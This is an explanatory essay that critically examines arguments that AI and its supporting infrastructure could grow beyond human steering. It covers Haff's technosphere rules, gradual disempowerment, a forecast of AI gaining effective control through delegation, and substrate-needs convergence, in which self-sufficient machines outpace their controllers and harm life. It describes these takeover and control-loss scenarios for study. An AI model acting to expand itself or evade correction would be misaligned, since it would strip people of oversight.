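# Could AI and Digital Infrastructure Become a Self-Expanding System That People Depend On and Cannot Steer?

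## What is being claimed, and where the idea began

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a computer program that runs on hardware people build, power and repair. When somebody types a question into a chatbot, the question travels to a data centre, a building full of computers, where specialised chips do the arithmetic that produces the answer. The chips draw electricity through a grid connection that a utility company planned and built. Cooling equipment carries away their heat, and technicians replace the parts that fail. The chips come from factories that need their own engineers, power supply and machines made by other factories. Every answer depends on all of these parts, though it uses only a tiny share of each. If the grid connection fails, the answers stop when the backup power runs out, and if the chip factory closes, they continue for a while and then dwindle as the chips wear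 out.

The term "machine network" here means AI systems and the chips, data centres, power supply, factories and transport that keep them running. Some writers argue that this network could become an evolutionary process that expands regardless of the harm it causes, while the people who serve it lose the power to direct it. Peter Haff's version covers all technology, as part of a worldwide system he calls the technosphere, which also includes people and institutions. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, concerns machines that could operate without people, and predicts that selection among them would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for living things.

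### Five claims in one

The argument bundles five statements, and each of them could be true or false on its own:

1. Growth of the network causes further growth.
2. People come to depend on the network.
3. The network goes on depending on people.
4. The costs that the growth imposes on people have little or no influence on whether it continues.
5. Nobody can steer it, where steering means changing the pace or direction of its growth by deliberate decision at a bearable cost.

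Everyday cases show that these properties don't always occur together. A town depends completely on its waterworks, but the council can still vote to move the pipes. A toy craze can grow through its own popularity for a season, although nobody depends on the toy. A government might be able to halt a building programme but never consider the harm the programme does, so the harm has no influence even though the government can steer the programme.

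Unlike the other claims, the claim that the network will keep depending on people can be either reassuring or alarming. As long as data centres need technicians, the technicians can stop work, which gives people leverage over the machines. But the same need keeps people working for the network, and their wages give them a reason to want it to grow. If that need ever ended, the worry would be different, because the result would be self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and supporting industry that could maintain and multiply themselves with every human gone.

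None of the five requires a machine that wants anything. A forest fire spreads faster because it dries the wood ahead of it. A household depends on its boiler. No driver in a traffic jam wants the jam, and none of them can end it. The people involved in the machine network do have intentions: engineers want salaries, firms want profit, and customers want answers. The claim is that these intentions could add up to an expansion that nobody chose.

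### Natural selection

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. Nobody has to intend it. In *The Units of Selection*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) stated its conditions without mentioning genes: variation (individuals differ), unequal reproduction (the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates) and heredity (offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce). The mechanism of heredity does not matter, so traits can pass through culture as well as through genes. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster.

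Lewontin's most relevant example here involves nonliving molecules. Spiegelman and his colleagues put strands of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, into a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies RNA. Copying errors produced mutants. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, a mixture that starts half and half contains about 35 mutants for every original after twenty minutes. Without the added substance, both kinds doubled every minute, so their proportions stayed the same. The molecules had no goals, and whether a mutation was an advantage depended entirely on what was in the tube.

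Selection can also favour something that ruins the system it lives in. Lewontin treated cancer as natural selection among the cells of one body, in which certain cells lose the normal control on their growth, multiply fast and crowd out the rest. These cells succeed at multiplying even though they harm the body. People who worry about the machine network make a similar point when they say that the harm it does would not restrain it.

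The conditions are useful as a checklist, but meeting them does not guarantee that a population will change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives several exceptions, including cases where selection holds several variants in balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha described another. Some parents with a trait may have many offspring that do not resemble them, while other parents with the same trait have few offspring that do. On average, parents with the trait have more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, yet the trait does not spread. A popular AI model whose many successors had little in common with it would be an example. Lewontin himself complained that biologists had accepted selection on molecules, cells and whole species with almost no direct evidence for it, and the same caution applies to claims about selection on AI systems.

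For AI, the relevant population would consist of lineages. A lineage is a line of systems linked by descent, such as a model and the versions that people have copied, tuned or distilled from it (distilling a model means training a new one on its outputs). In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue that such lineages increasingly meet the conditions, because deployment and distillation multiply them, training makes them differ, and they compete for computing resources, capital and attention. Lo and Zhao add that none of this requires "any intention to reproduce". Other arguments about AI risk start from a machine with goals, which might protect itself in order to reach them, but refuting those arguments would not affect the five claims.

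### Feedback gain

"Growth causes growth" is true of almost any successful business, so the claim needs a number. Feedback gain is how much further growth one unit of growth causes. Suppose that a new data centre earns enough to pay for half of another one. That half pays for a quarter, the quarter for an eighth, and so on, and the total creeps up towards 2 without ever passing it. If each unit causes nine tenths of a unit more, the total is 10. In general, for a gain g below one, the sum is

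1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

The sum has no limit if the gain is one or more. Each round of growth is as large as the one before if the gain is exactly one, and larger if the gain is above one.

Two features of this formula complicate measurement. When the gain is close to one, a small error in it greatly changes the total. A gain of 0.8 gives a total of 5, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100, so a measurement of 0.9, plus or minus 0.1, covers everything from a modest boost to endless growth. The gain alone also does not show how fast growth happens. With a gain of 1.1, the rounds double in size about every seven rounds, which takes about seven months if a round lasts a month and more than fourteen years if a round lasts two years.

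Fast growth is therefore weak evidence of self-sustaining growth. If investors keep paying for new data centres out of other income, the network can expand quickly with a gain far below one, but the expansion will stop soon after the payments do. Even a gain above one may not last, because it falls if land, electricity or customers run short.

### External cost

An external cost falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. For example, a bar might play loud music until two in the morning. The customers are happy and the owner makes a profit, but the family upstairs loses sleep. The price of the beer doesn't account for that lost sleep, so the bar will keep playing music as long as the drinks sell.

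The outcome changes when a rule, such as a noise limit backed by a fine, turns the family's loss into the owner's loss. Whether such losses influence the growth of the machine network therefore depends on laws, prices and liability as much as on machines, and may vary by type of loss and by country.

### Butler's letter

By the 1840s, machines that made other machines were common enough in England that Benjamin Disraeli put them in a novel. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and within a year his American colleague Asa Gray was explaining it with the example of boats, which would pass on their improvements "if boats could engender". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about self-reproducing machines, traces how several writers then combined the two ideas. The first was Samuel Butler, a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin Among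 the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", appeared in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863.

Butler proposed that machines form a new kingdom beside plants and animals, and that usefulness to people has done for them what natural selection does for living things. In his example, the watch developed from the clock, which may one day die out as the early reptiles did. People begin as the machines' breeders but lose control of them. Butler wrote that more people each day spend their lives tending or improving machines, and that man will eventually be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". The ruling machines, he wrote, will be free of ambition and greed, with "a spirit that knows no wants".

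Butler thought the arrangement might be comfortable. He guessed that machines would treat people kindly because they would need us to fuel them, repair them, help produce new ones and reuse the old ones. He compared this to the way people look after the horses and sheep they depend on. The comparison is weaker than Butler suggested, because a farmer who depends on his sheep has good reason to feed them but no reason to set them free. Butler recognized that his guess would hold only until machines could reproduce on their own, which he thought remote but possible, "inasmuch as man's interest lies in that direction".

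Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and says that if we cannot do this, it proves our servitude has already begun. That conclusion is hasty, because a society that could not survive the loss of all its machines might still be able to choose which ones to build, how many and where, and steering requires only that.

It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant it. Commentators disagree about whether he wanted to support Darwin or mock him, and two years later he took nearly the opposite view, describing machines as extra limbs of the human body. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he returned to the darker view and added two claims. The first was that machines live off people's preference for material gain, which makes the costs part of the argument. The second was that a machine doesn't have to copy itself, because machines of many kinds can reproduce together,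 much as a plant relies on the bee. Similarly, a data centre cannot build another data centre, but the modern argument requires only that the network as a whole can grow.

In a paper from about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall filled in details that Butler's letter had left vague. He imagined a machine that makes others like itself with slight accidental differences, so that those best at getting fuel stay active longest. This meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. Marshall read the paper to a discussion club in Cambridge, but it did not appear in the scientific literature until 1994.

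### Farmer and Belin

More than a century after Butler's letter, J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, of the law firm Shute, Mihaly and Weinberger, restated the idea in terms of computers. In *Artificial Life* (1991), they predicted that within fifty to a hundred years a new class of organisms would emerge, designed by people at first and then evolving into something else. They thought this would happen whether or not anyone studied it, because there was money in it.

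In Farmer and Belin's account, the early forms depend on people. Engineers alter a car's blueprint to suit the market, and in that sense the car "evolves", to the benefit of both sides. This is much faster than biological evolution because designers can pass on improvements directly instead of waiting for lucky accidents. Later, the products themselves may get control of their blueprints. Farmer and Belin also expected computers to exert more control over people as people relied on them more. They asserted this last step more than they argued for it, and the waterworks is a reason to doubt that control follows automatically from dependence.

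Their most vivid example, a case of feedback gain, comes from a NASA-sponsored study group that looked at machines that would mine aluminium on the Moon and build copies of themselves. The group concluded that 100 metric tons of equipment would be enough to start, and Farmer and Belin called the return on the first investment "almost unlimited". Such a return means a gain above one, which would hold only while the machines could make every part they needed. If any component had to come from Earth, growth would be limited by the rate of deliveries. The same caution applies to their remark that factories were already making Macintosh computers with virtually no human intervention. Few people may have worked on the assembly line, but others mined the metals, designed the chips and drove the lorries.

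Farmer and Belin's greatest worry about steering was weapons. Nuclear arms had shown how hard it is for governments to agree to dismantle them. With self-reproducing war machines, governments might agree and still be unable to act, because the machines "may be literally out of our control". The political difficulty of reaching an agreement is not evidence that people would lack the physical power to carry it out. Farmer and Belin also did not think the outcome was settled. They believed that people would shape the first artificial organisms, and urged them to do it well.

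Their essay, like Butler's letter, consists of analogy and extrapolation. Lo and Zhao open with Butler's guess about kindness and restate it so that a model can test whether depending on people makes it advantageous for an AI lineage to benefit them. It might not, since a lineage could live on human resources and gain no advantage over its rivals by giving anything back.

### Which evidence bears on which claim

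Conceptual arguments and mathematical models can show how the five claims are related, for example whether harm to people would matter because the network depends on them. They cannot show that any of the claims is true. That requires observations, and each kind of observation supports only fairly narrow conclusions.

Figures on construction, spending and power use can help show whether growth causes further growth, provided they separate the network's earnings from investors' money. Studies of jobs and of the tasks that still require people test whether the network continues to depend on people. Experiments in which AI systems copy themselves or compete, along with field reports of similar behaviour, can show whether these systems vary, inherit traits and reproduce at unequal rates. They can also show whether the variants that spread are the ones that serve people, which is relevant to the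 claim about harm to people.

Outages show how much people depend on digital systems, because people find out within hours what no longer works. Attempts to restrict these systems are the closest thing to a direct test of whether people can steer them. A failed ban is poor evidence that steering is impossible if nobody tried to enforce it, but much better evidence if the government had to withdraw it because its hospitals could not work without the system.

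## The argument that people serve a technical system they cannot steer

Peter Haff, a physicist who became a professor of geology and civil engineering at Duke University, tried to describe technology the way an earth scientist describes the atmosphere. Geologists divide the planet's surface into spheres of air, water, rock and life. In *Technology as a Geological Phenomenon* (2013), Haff proposed a fifth, the technosphere, which includes nearly everyone alive as well as their technology. In a conversation with the philosopher Erich Hörl, published by the Berlin arts centre HKW, he said it would include the bottles of water on the table, the internet, and art museums and their art.

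According to Haff, the older spheres share five properties, which the philosopher Mendes lists in *Does the Sustainability of the Anthropocene Technosphere Imply an Existential Risk* (2021). They extend around the globe, take some of their materials from earlier spheres, leave those spheres working, recycle their waste, and run without human control. Technology plainly has the first property and is bad at recycling. Whether it runs without human control is contentious. Haff did not deny that people build and operate every piece of technology. He claimed that the whole had outgrown them, because nobody designed it and people can no longer survive outside it.

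### Rules about size

Haff's *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene* (2014) turned this claim into six rules. The historian of science Renn explains in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* that Haff borrowed his method from statistical physics. A physicist can describe motorway traffic by the density of cars and ignore the individual drivers. The method deliberately leaves out the drivers' reasons, and much of the dispute with Haff is about whether this omission matters.

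The rule of inaccessibility is that large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in it. A cloud company, which rents out computing power, can influence a nurse only through something her own size, such as the login screen on her ward. The rule of reciprocity is that people can interact directly only with systems their own size. Somebody who asks a chatbot a question touches a keyboard, but not the transistors in the chip or the power grid. Haff points out in his blog post *3.1 What I mean by a system* that people can use a computer without knowing what is inside it.

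Everyday experience supports both rules, but they restrict only direct contact. A minister can close a power station by signing an order, while touching nothing bigger than a pen.

The rule of impotence is that most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems. A customer who closes an account with a cloud company does not change where it builds its next data centre. If an engineer resigns in protest, the company hires another. Mendes points out that governments don't easily change policy in response to complaints either, but notes that sabotage is an exception, since a small group can black out part of a country's grid. Sabotage is still a poor way to steer, because saboteurs cannot choose what the utility builds afterwards.

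The rule applies to most people as individuals. A few people may still have a great deal of influence, and a large group may have power even if each member has none. For example, voters together decide an election, even though a single vote almost never does.

Renn draws on work by the political scientist Dirk Messner to discuss a separate question, whether people can act together. Messner and his collaborators list conditions that make cooperation possible, including trust, communication, fairness and enforcement. Governments may fail to agree because these conditions are missing at the international level, which people could try to change. The historian Paul Edwards is gloomier. In a passage that the blog Daily Planet reproduces, he points to 26 years of climate negotiations that produced a weak agreement, although he also sees "real power in leadership". His example shows that collective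 action on a worldwide system is slow and often disappointing, but not that some property of technology prevents it.

### Ashby's principle and the rule of control

Haff's rule of control is that people cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than they do. He bases it on the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. Ashby's principle is that a controller needs at least as many responses as the system has behaviours that require different responses.

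Suppose that a data centre can suffer twelve kinds of fault and its operator knows three repair procedures. Suppose also that any one procedure gives a different result for each fault. The operator has to spread three procedures over twelve faults, so at least one procedure must cover four faults or more, and those end in at least four different results. In general, with D disturbances and R responses,

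number of different outcomes ≥ D / R.

The operator wants only one outcome, normal service. To get it every time, R must be at least as large as D. Using the same three procedures faster or more cleverly won't help.

In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) applies the principle to technology as a whole. The technosphere has run worldwide for years, although nobody understands its underlying dynamics. Haff takes this as a sign that it has more behaviours than the people trying to control it know about or could regulate. He contrasts it with a navy ship, whose designers can match the controls to what the crew can do. Nobody did that for the technosphere or designed the internet, data centres and power grids to be run from one place.

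The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if every disturbance needs its own response, and often that isn't so. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees with two responses, heat on and heat off. The air in the room can be in an astronomical number of states, but nearly all the differences between them are irrelevant to the temperature. Similarly, a government could cap the electricity used by data centres by refusing new grid connections, without knowing what any server computes. But if it wanted to prevent one harmful use of AI among millions of harmless ones, it would be in the same position as the operator with three procedures. Ashby's principle is therefore a good reason to doubt that anyone can manage the machine network in detail, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone can change its pace.

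Haff's rule also compares the system with a single human being, but the controllers of large systems are usually organisations with thousands of staff and their own computers. *Taming the Technosphere in an Age of AI Ascendency and Information Plenitude* extends this point to AI, which may let people understand worldwide processes that no brain could take in. This could work, but if people can follow what the network is doing only with the help of AI, their ability to steer the network depends on the network itself.

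### Performance and provision

The last two rules are about what people and the technosphere do for each other. The rule of performance is that most people must do at least some tasks that support the technosphere's metabolism, Haff's word for its use of energy and materials. In the machine network, technicians replace servers, and customers pay for subscriptions and restart their routers. In Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere*, a defender of Haff says "we work for infrastructure as much as infrastructure works for us", which fairly describes most people's lives. Haff allowed for a few exceptions, such as hermits, and added that from the technosphere's point of view the sick and the homeless are "broken parts".

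Under the rule of provision, the technosphere must provide most people with an environment in which they can survive and function. For a data-centre technician, that includes wages, training and breathable air. Haff (2018), in *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, describes how a system uses incentives and force to keep its human parts at work. A student goes to university because a degree improves her prospects, and sits exams because the university would otherwise expel her. Similarly, the technician works to earn a salary and avoid being fired.

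A system that consists partly of people and cannot run without them will stop if too many of them die or stop working. To last, it must therefore keep most of them alive and able to work. This rule gives Samuel Butler's guess that machines would look after us a better foundation, because it doesn't depend on machines being kind. But the rule guarantees less than Butler promised. It requires only that most people be able to function, not that everyone survive or that people be happy or free, so a mining town where the company owns every house and shop could satisfy it.

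The rule also does not guarantee that provision will continue, and Haff thinks growth could make it fail. Performance and provision form a feedback loop, because people want the gadgets and services that the technosphere offers, and their work and spending help it expand. He argues that growth is to be expected when energy is abundant, because the system has more ways to increase its energy use than to hold it steady. There are also many ways to use less energy, so this count is a better argument against a steady level than for growth. Faster growth brings more side effects, such as new pathogens, cyber weapons and climate damage. If these come faster than people can adjust, people will no longer be able to do their tasks, and the technosphere will lose its coherence.

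People are the slow parts in that story, and Haff's definitions leave open what happens if something faster takes over their tasks. His post on provision gives the example of a shirt button. The thread and the buttonhole keep the button in place, and the button holds the shirt together. If the button cracks and falls off, it ends up in the bin, because a system cannot be expected to provide for a part that has stopped performing. *4.1 What is a part?* adds that anything that fills the role counts as a part, whatever its intrinsic properties. Together, these statements mean that the rule of provision protects people only while they fill the roles. Haff was writing about systems in general, but this point connects his argument to the recent ones about AI.

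### When machines can do the work

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that the economy, the state and culture serve people partly because they need people's work and consent, and that this incentive weakens if AI replaces the work. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages loses money when workers fall ill, emigrate or strike, so it has a financial reason to run hospitals and listen to complaints. If its revenue came mainly from taxes on data centres, that reason would largely disappear, even if its officials were just as decent.

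People can stop working without losing all their influence. Most pensioners no longer work, but governments keep paying them because pensioners vote and because younger people expect to be old one day. A defender of the argument could reply that these protections developed in societies that needed workers, and that the officials, judges and police officers who uphold them are workers too. No society has yet handed nearly all of its work to machines, so there is no historical case that could settle the matter. Still, a call-centre worker whose job goes to an AI system remains a customer, a taxpayer and a voter, and the argument holds only if those roles lose their importance as well.

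Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how control might slip away through ordinary business decisions. (Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI when the paper came out.) Their account goes roughly as follows:

1. People hand small tasks to AI, such as composing emails, because it saves time.
2. Companies that refuse to rely on AI fall behind competitors that do.
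3. AI sets a pace that only more AI can match, so companies put whole departments and supply chains under its management.
4. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back.
5. Markets and essential infrastructure can no longer run without AI. Switching it off would cut off people's livelihoods, and a country that removed it from its armed forces would be at the mercy of others.
6. Effective control now lies with the AI systems, although nobody decided to hand it over.

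Hendrycks and his co-authors present this as a forecast and give no measurements to support it. The first step is easy to accept. The second depends on the market, because customers or the law may require a human, as they do with judges.

The third step is a feedback loop in which handing over some tasks forces a company to hand over more. Delegation would spread through the whole company only if the feedback gain stayed at one or above, meaning that every ten tasks handed over forced the company to hand over at least ten more. Hendrycks and colleagues assume a cycle of escalating reliance but do not explain why the gain should stay that high.

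The fourth step is plausible for skills that people rarely practise, though they can relearn many of these skills if they have time and a teacher.

The weakest step is from the fifth to the sixth. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI with power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. The comparison weakens their argument, because people do steer power grids. Governments decide which kinds of power station may connect and what they may emit, and the electricity supply continues while the mix of fuels changes. As with the town's waterworks, to show that people have lost control, one would have to show that they cannot change the system while it runs, as well as that they depend on it.

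Two arguments could fill this gap. The first is that a country that orders its army to use slower but more controllable systems may lose to a country that does not, so steering depends on whether rivals can reach an agreement and check that the others are keeping it. The second, described by Kulveit and colleagues, is that people may lose the leverage to demand a change if governments and companies no longer need most of them. Each argument would make the sixth step more believable, but each is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

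The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that governments still have a good deal of control. It argues that states could sabotage a rival's AI project with relative ease, by cyberattack or by physical attacks on data centres, and that fear of such sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate the others with AI. It also calls on governments to track advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying them to terrorists. This is consistent with the passage on lost control, which is about a later time when AI has become indispensable. But the paper also recommends that states strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, which would bring that time closer. It recommends this despite warning about the entanglement, which is some evidence that competition is as strong as it claims.

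### Who decides

Calling a system autonomous can also hide the people who make decisions in it. In *Fighting the Technosphere, and other Anthropocenic Angsts (A Kitchen Debate)*, Hecht and Edwards (2016) stage a debate about Haff's idea, which one of them finds inspiring and the other regressive. The critic objects that Haff gives technology needs and powers of its own and treats politics as whack-a-mole, too weak to restrain technology.

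The complaint applies easily to the machine network. Before a data centre opens, a board approves the spending, investors provide the money, local officials permit construction, and a utility agrees to supply the power, and any of them could have refused. If a writer describes the data centre as the work of an autonomous system, the reader never learns who agreed to it or what they stood to gain. Renn worries about a related problem, "subject swapping", in which people credit some larger power with agency and then rely on it instead of dealing with their conflicts.

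Haff answered this kind of criticism at length. In section 2.3 of Haff (2018), *The Anthropocene Illusion*, he explains that he leaves human purposes out at first to avoid assuming that people are in charge. He writes that because people have purposes, they readily see those purposes as the cause of whatever happens. For example, someone who orders a book and receives it concludes that it came because of the order. In the conversation HKW published, he accepts that people control technology locally, but compares them to a molecule carried by a wave.

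His defender in the *Technosphere Magazine* debate gives a more concrete example. When part of a power grid fails, a swarm of people and machines puts it back into service at once, "as if it were autonomous". This shows how strongly a large system resists interruption, but it less clearly shows autonomy, because the utility sends out the repair crews, and it does so because its customers want the power back.

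An exchange on Haff's blog shows a more serious difficulty. A reader suggested that people support technology because things like smartphones have become part of their identity. Haff replied that this might be true, but was only the particular form taken by a deeper necessity, which is that the technosphere requires human support to function. That reply could explain any decision to expand, whatever the motive. If decisions to hold back then count as merely local, no decision could be evidence against the theory.

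Haff did, however, make a testable prediction. He wrote in the 2013 paper that policies are likely to fail or take effect slowly if they consider only human well-being and ignore technology's need to keep using energy and materials at a high rate.

Past laws give this prediction some support, but they count against the broader claim that people cannot steer the system. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers switched to substitutes, so governments had deliberately changed a worldwide industry at a bearable cost. Haff would expect such a change to succeed, because people could still buy refrigerators. Requiring data centres to run on cleaner electricity would be a similar change. Limiting how many data centres companies may build would be a harder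 test of whether people can steer, because it would restrict growth.

Other critics object to the detached point of view. Jonathan Donges and colleagues (2017), in a passage that Mendes quotes, found it incompatible with the humanistic outlook behind discussions of sustainability. Haff replied that paying attention to physical necessity shows which humanitarian goals are achievable. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not show that he has identified the necessities correctly. Mendes says that people created the problem and only they can solve it. But people may be unable to solve a problem they created, just as a person who starts a forest fire may be unable to put it out. Gaian Systems, a site about the Earth as a self-regulating system, claims only "some small hope of steering" the technosphere.

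Haff himself has a similar hope. He suggests a short-term compromise in which people support growth in total energy use and, in return, more of the energy goes to fields such as medicine or removing carbon from the air. Somebody would have to redirect growth toward those fields, so his compromise assumes some of the steering that his rules seem to exclude. He rules out a steady state more firmly, because he thinks that human well-being will keep requiring innovation, and that innovation will keep requiring more energy.

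## The argument that machines would be selected for their own expansion

Haff's rule of provision protects people only while the technosphere depends on their work. The philosopher Forrest Landry's argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is that machines that didn't need people at all would gradually change in whatever ways kept their hardware running and spreading, and that living things would die as a side effect. (A substrate is the physical material a system is made of, such as silicon and metal for a computer and living cells for a person.) Remmelt Ellen, who calls Landry his mentor, has explained the idea in several essays. Will Petillo, who interviewed Ellen for a podcast, condensed it in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* Petillo tries to show only that the argument is plausible, and doesn't say whether he believes it.

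The argument is about self-sufficient AI, which does not exist. When machines might become self-sufficient is a separate question. "Alignment" in Petillo's title means building AI whose goals match people's. He supposes that engineers have aligned a superintelligence, an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself, and asks whether it would stay aligned.

### The steps

Petillo lists nine statements. Slightly rearranged, they amount to seven premises and a conclusion:

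1. Self-sufficient machinery repairs, replaces and redesigns its own parts, so the parts change over time.
2. No controller, however intelligent, can detect or predict everything that the parts do to each other and to their surroundings.
3. Some of the effects that the controller misses help the parts that cause them to last longer or multiply.
4. Parts with such effects become more common than parts without them.
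5. The controller cannot correct these changes as fast as they arise, so they accumulate.
6. The conditions that hardware needs, or that its manufacture creates, harm living things.
7. Living things cannot hold their own against machines.

Therefore, self-sufficient machinery eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable, whatever goals its builders gave it.

A "part" here can be a chip, a whole factory, a piece of software or a recipe for making something.

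### A coolant that spreads

Suppose self-sufficient machinery runs a thousand chip plants. A central controller has instructions to keep the plants working and the rivers drinkable, and it tests the rivers for every poison on a list. At one plant, the software that manages the cooling system tries a new additive that stops the pipes from corroding, and the plant breaks down less often. Some of the additive, which isn't on the list, leaks into the river, where it kills the fish and would kill anyone who drank the water.

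A plant that rarely breaks down makes more equipment for new plants, and each new plant starts with the settings of the plant that equipped it. Suppose the number of plants with the additive grows by 10 per cent a year and the number without it by 5 per cent. The ratio of plants with the additive to plants without it then grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each year, and the additive takes about 150 years to spread from one plant in a thousand to half of all plants. It could spread much faster if existing plants also copied the settings of the most reliable ones. If the number using the additive doubled every year, it would spread from one plant to a thousand within ten years.

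In this story, the additive spreads because it protects pipes. It also poisons the river, though nothing intends that, and the death of the fish doesn't affect how fast the additive spreads. The harm is an externality, and nobody is left to impose a fine for it.

The controller could do better by keeping fish in samples of river water and checking whether they survive. Ellen replies to such proposals that every check removes only the harms it detects and leaves the ones it misses, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. That is a real problem for a list of known poisons, but less of one for a test that measures the harm itself. The example is also weak because a harmless additive that protected the pipes equally well would have spread just as fast. One poisoned river would lead to a dead planet only if harmful solutions kept arising and kept outcompeting harmless ones.

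### No planner required

An older argument, instrumental convergence, also leads to the conclusion that machines would take resources. According to this argument, an AI that plans ahead will seek electricity and computing power because they are useful for almost any goal. The usual example is a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and which would take over steel mills to make more. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry compares his own argument with this one. He says the tendency to expand would come from the larger feedback loop between the machines, their builders and the environment, even if no machine represented expansion as a goal. He likens this to animals that build nests without knowing why.

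In substrate-needs convergence, one plant tries the additive, and plants like that one multiply. It would be instrumental convergence if a planner had worked out that reliable plants would serve its goals and ordered the additive for all of them.

The two problems also need different remedies. Giving a planner the right goals would deal with instrumental convergence, at least for that planner. According to Petillo, standard thinking about alignment requires engineers to instil goals reliably, know which goals they themselves would accept, choose goals that humanity as a whole would accept, and make sure that people use the safe systems instead of reckless ones. He adds a fifth requirement, that a system that starts out safe must stay safe at large scale and over the long term.

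### Which premises hold

Self-sufficient machinery would certainly change. Petillo's list of causes includes bits flipped by cosmic rays, code learned from experience, new arrangements of hardware and new connections between old parts. Only heritable changes matter for selection, such as a new setting in the cooling software that passes to every plant that copies it. (Whether today's AI systems evolve in this sense is a dispute of its own.)

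No controller could track everything, also because sensors are noisy and every model leaves something out. Petillo asks whether the world behaves more like a gas or like three bodies orbiting one another. In a gas, the motions of the molecules average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. With three orbiting bodies, a small error in the starting positions grows exponentially. If an error doubles every month, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends useful forecasts by only about ten months.

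However, a controller can often manage without long forecasts. A cyclist cannot predict how she will wobble a minute from now, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble as it comes. Suppose that an error doubles each month, that the controller then removes a fraction c of it, and that a new error of size n appears. Next month's error is

2(1 − c) × (this month's error) + n.

The error settles at 2n when c = 3/4, but grows without limit when c is one half or less. Incomplete knowledge therefore doesn't lead to runaway error as long as the controller detects enough of what goes wrong. A commenter on Petillo's post made a similar objection. They agreed that some error is inevitable but disputed that small errors must compound.

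Some effects do help their causes, and parasites survive this way. Petillo mentions toxoplasma, which makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. When a cat eats an infected rat, the parasite reproduces inside the cat. Petillo also compares runaway parts to cancer cells, most of which the immune system suppresses. He leaves open whether a superintelligence would suppress such parts better or worse than an immune system does, although much of the argument depends on the answer.

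Petillo treats it as uncontroversial that selection would favour growth, but this claim needs more argument. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies in existence, and a design can do that by lasting longer. If chips that ran for a century replaced chips that ran for six years, the machinery might need fewer chip factories.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, that correction cannot keep up, which several commenters on the post call the main crux. Petillo states it in absolute terms, claiming that a superintelligence would need more control than any system could have, but says that proving this is beyond the scope of his post. Ellen argues that correction cannot keep up because control works only through what a system can sense, model and compute, while selection works through every physical effect of its parts.

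Selection does cover more effects than a controller does, but that does not prove that it wins. A controller only has to manage the effects that both help a part spread and harm people. It can also guard the copying. If no plant may open until its design matches an approved blueprint, an additive that one plant discovers will stay at that plant, whether or not anyone understands what it does to fish. Defenders can reply that machinery with fixed blueprints could not adapt and would eventually fail. So the controller has to approve some changes, and it may approve a bad one. How often it would do so is an engineering question, and nobody in this debate has measured it.

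Petillo illustrates the conflict between hardware and life by pointing out that making silicon wafers involves temperatures and chemicals that are deadly to people. Those conditions exist inside the equipment, but technicians work a few metres away. Ellen says that hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, which counts against the idea that machines would need to change the climate. The more convincing version of the argument is that machines would lose nothing by poisoning a river, and would save the effort of keeping it clean. Petillo makes this point when he says that people have a built-in reason to protect nature, because they would die without it, and that machines on a different substrate would have no such reason.

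To support the claim that living things would lose, Landry says on The Jim Rutt Show that no animal can stop a bulldozer and no tree makes a substance that stops a saw. People would be similarly unable to stop self-sufficient machines. The comparison shows that the stronger side can win, but not that it would take everything, since people have bulldozers and have still set up nature reserves.

People might try to protect themselves by staying useful to machines. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, a lay summary of a dialogue by Landry, presents his case that attempts to keep machines aligned from outside must fail in the long term. Ellen adds the economic part of the argument by considering the kinds of work people could offer. Machines would already be stronger and think faster, and they would not need human bodies to reproduce. This conclusion is a little hasty,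 because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. But she gains only if his wages cost less than the time he saves her is worth, and there is no guarantee that people's work would be worth the land and energy needed to keep them alive.

### Error correction and what it leaves out

Engineers can make copying errors extremely rare. Suppose a machine stores three copies of every bit, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping during a year. At the end of the year, the machine takes a majority vote and repairs any copy that disagrees. The vote is wrong only if at least two copies have flipped, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, it happens about once in a hundred million, and adding more copies can make it as rare as needed.

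Voting among copies helps only if the copies are right more often than wrong and fail independently. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, the researcher Anders Sandberg describes a threshold of this kind, an error rate below which people can combine unreliable processes into a far more reliable one. He thinks something similar might happen with AI.

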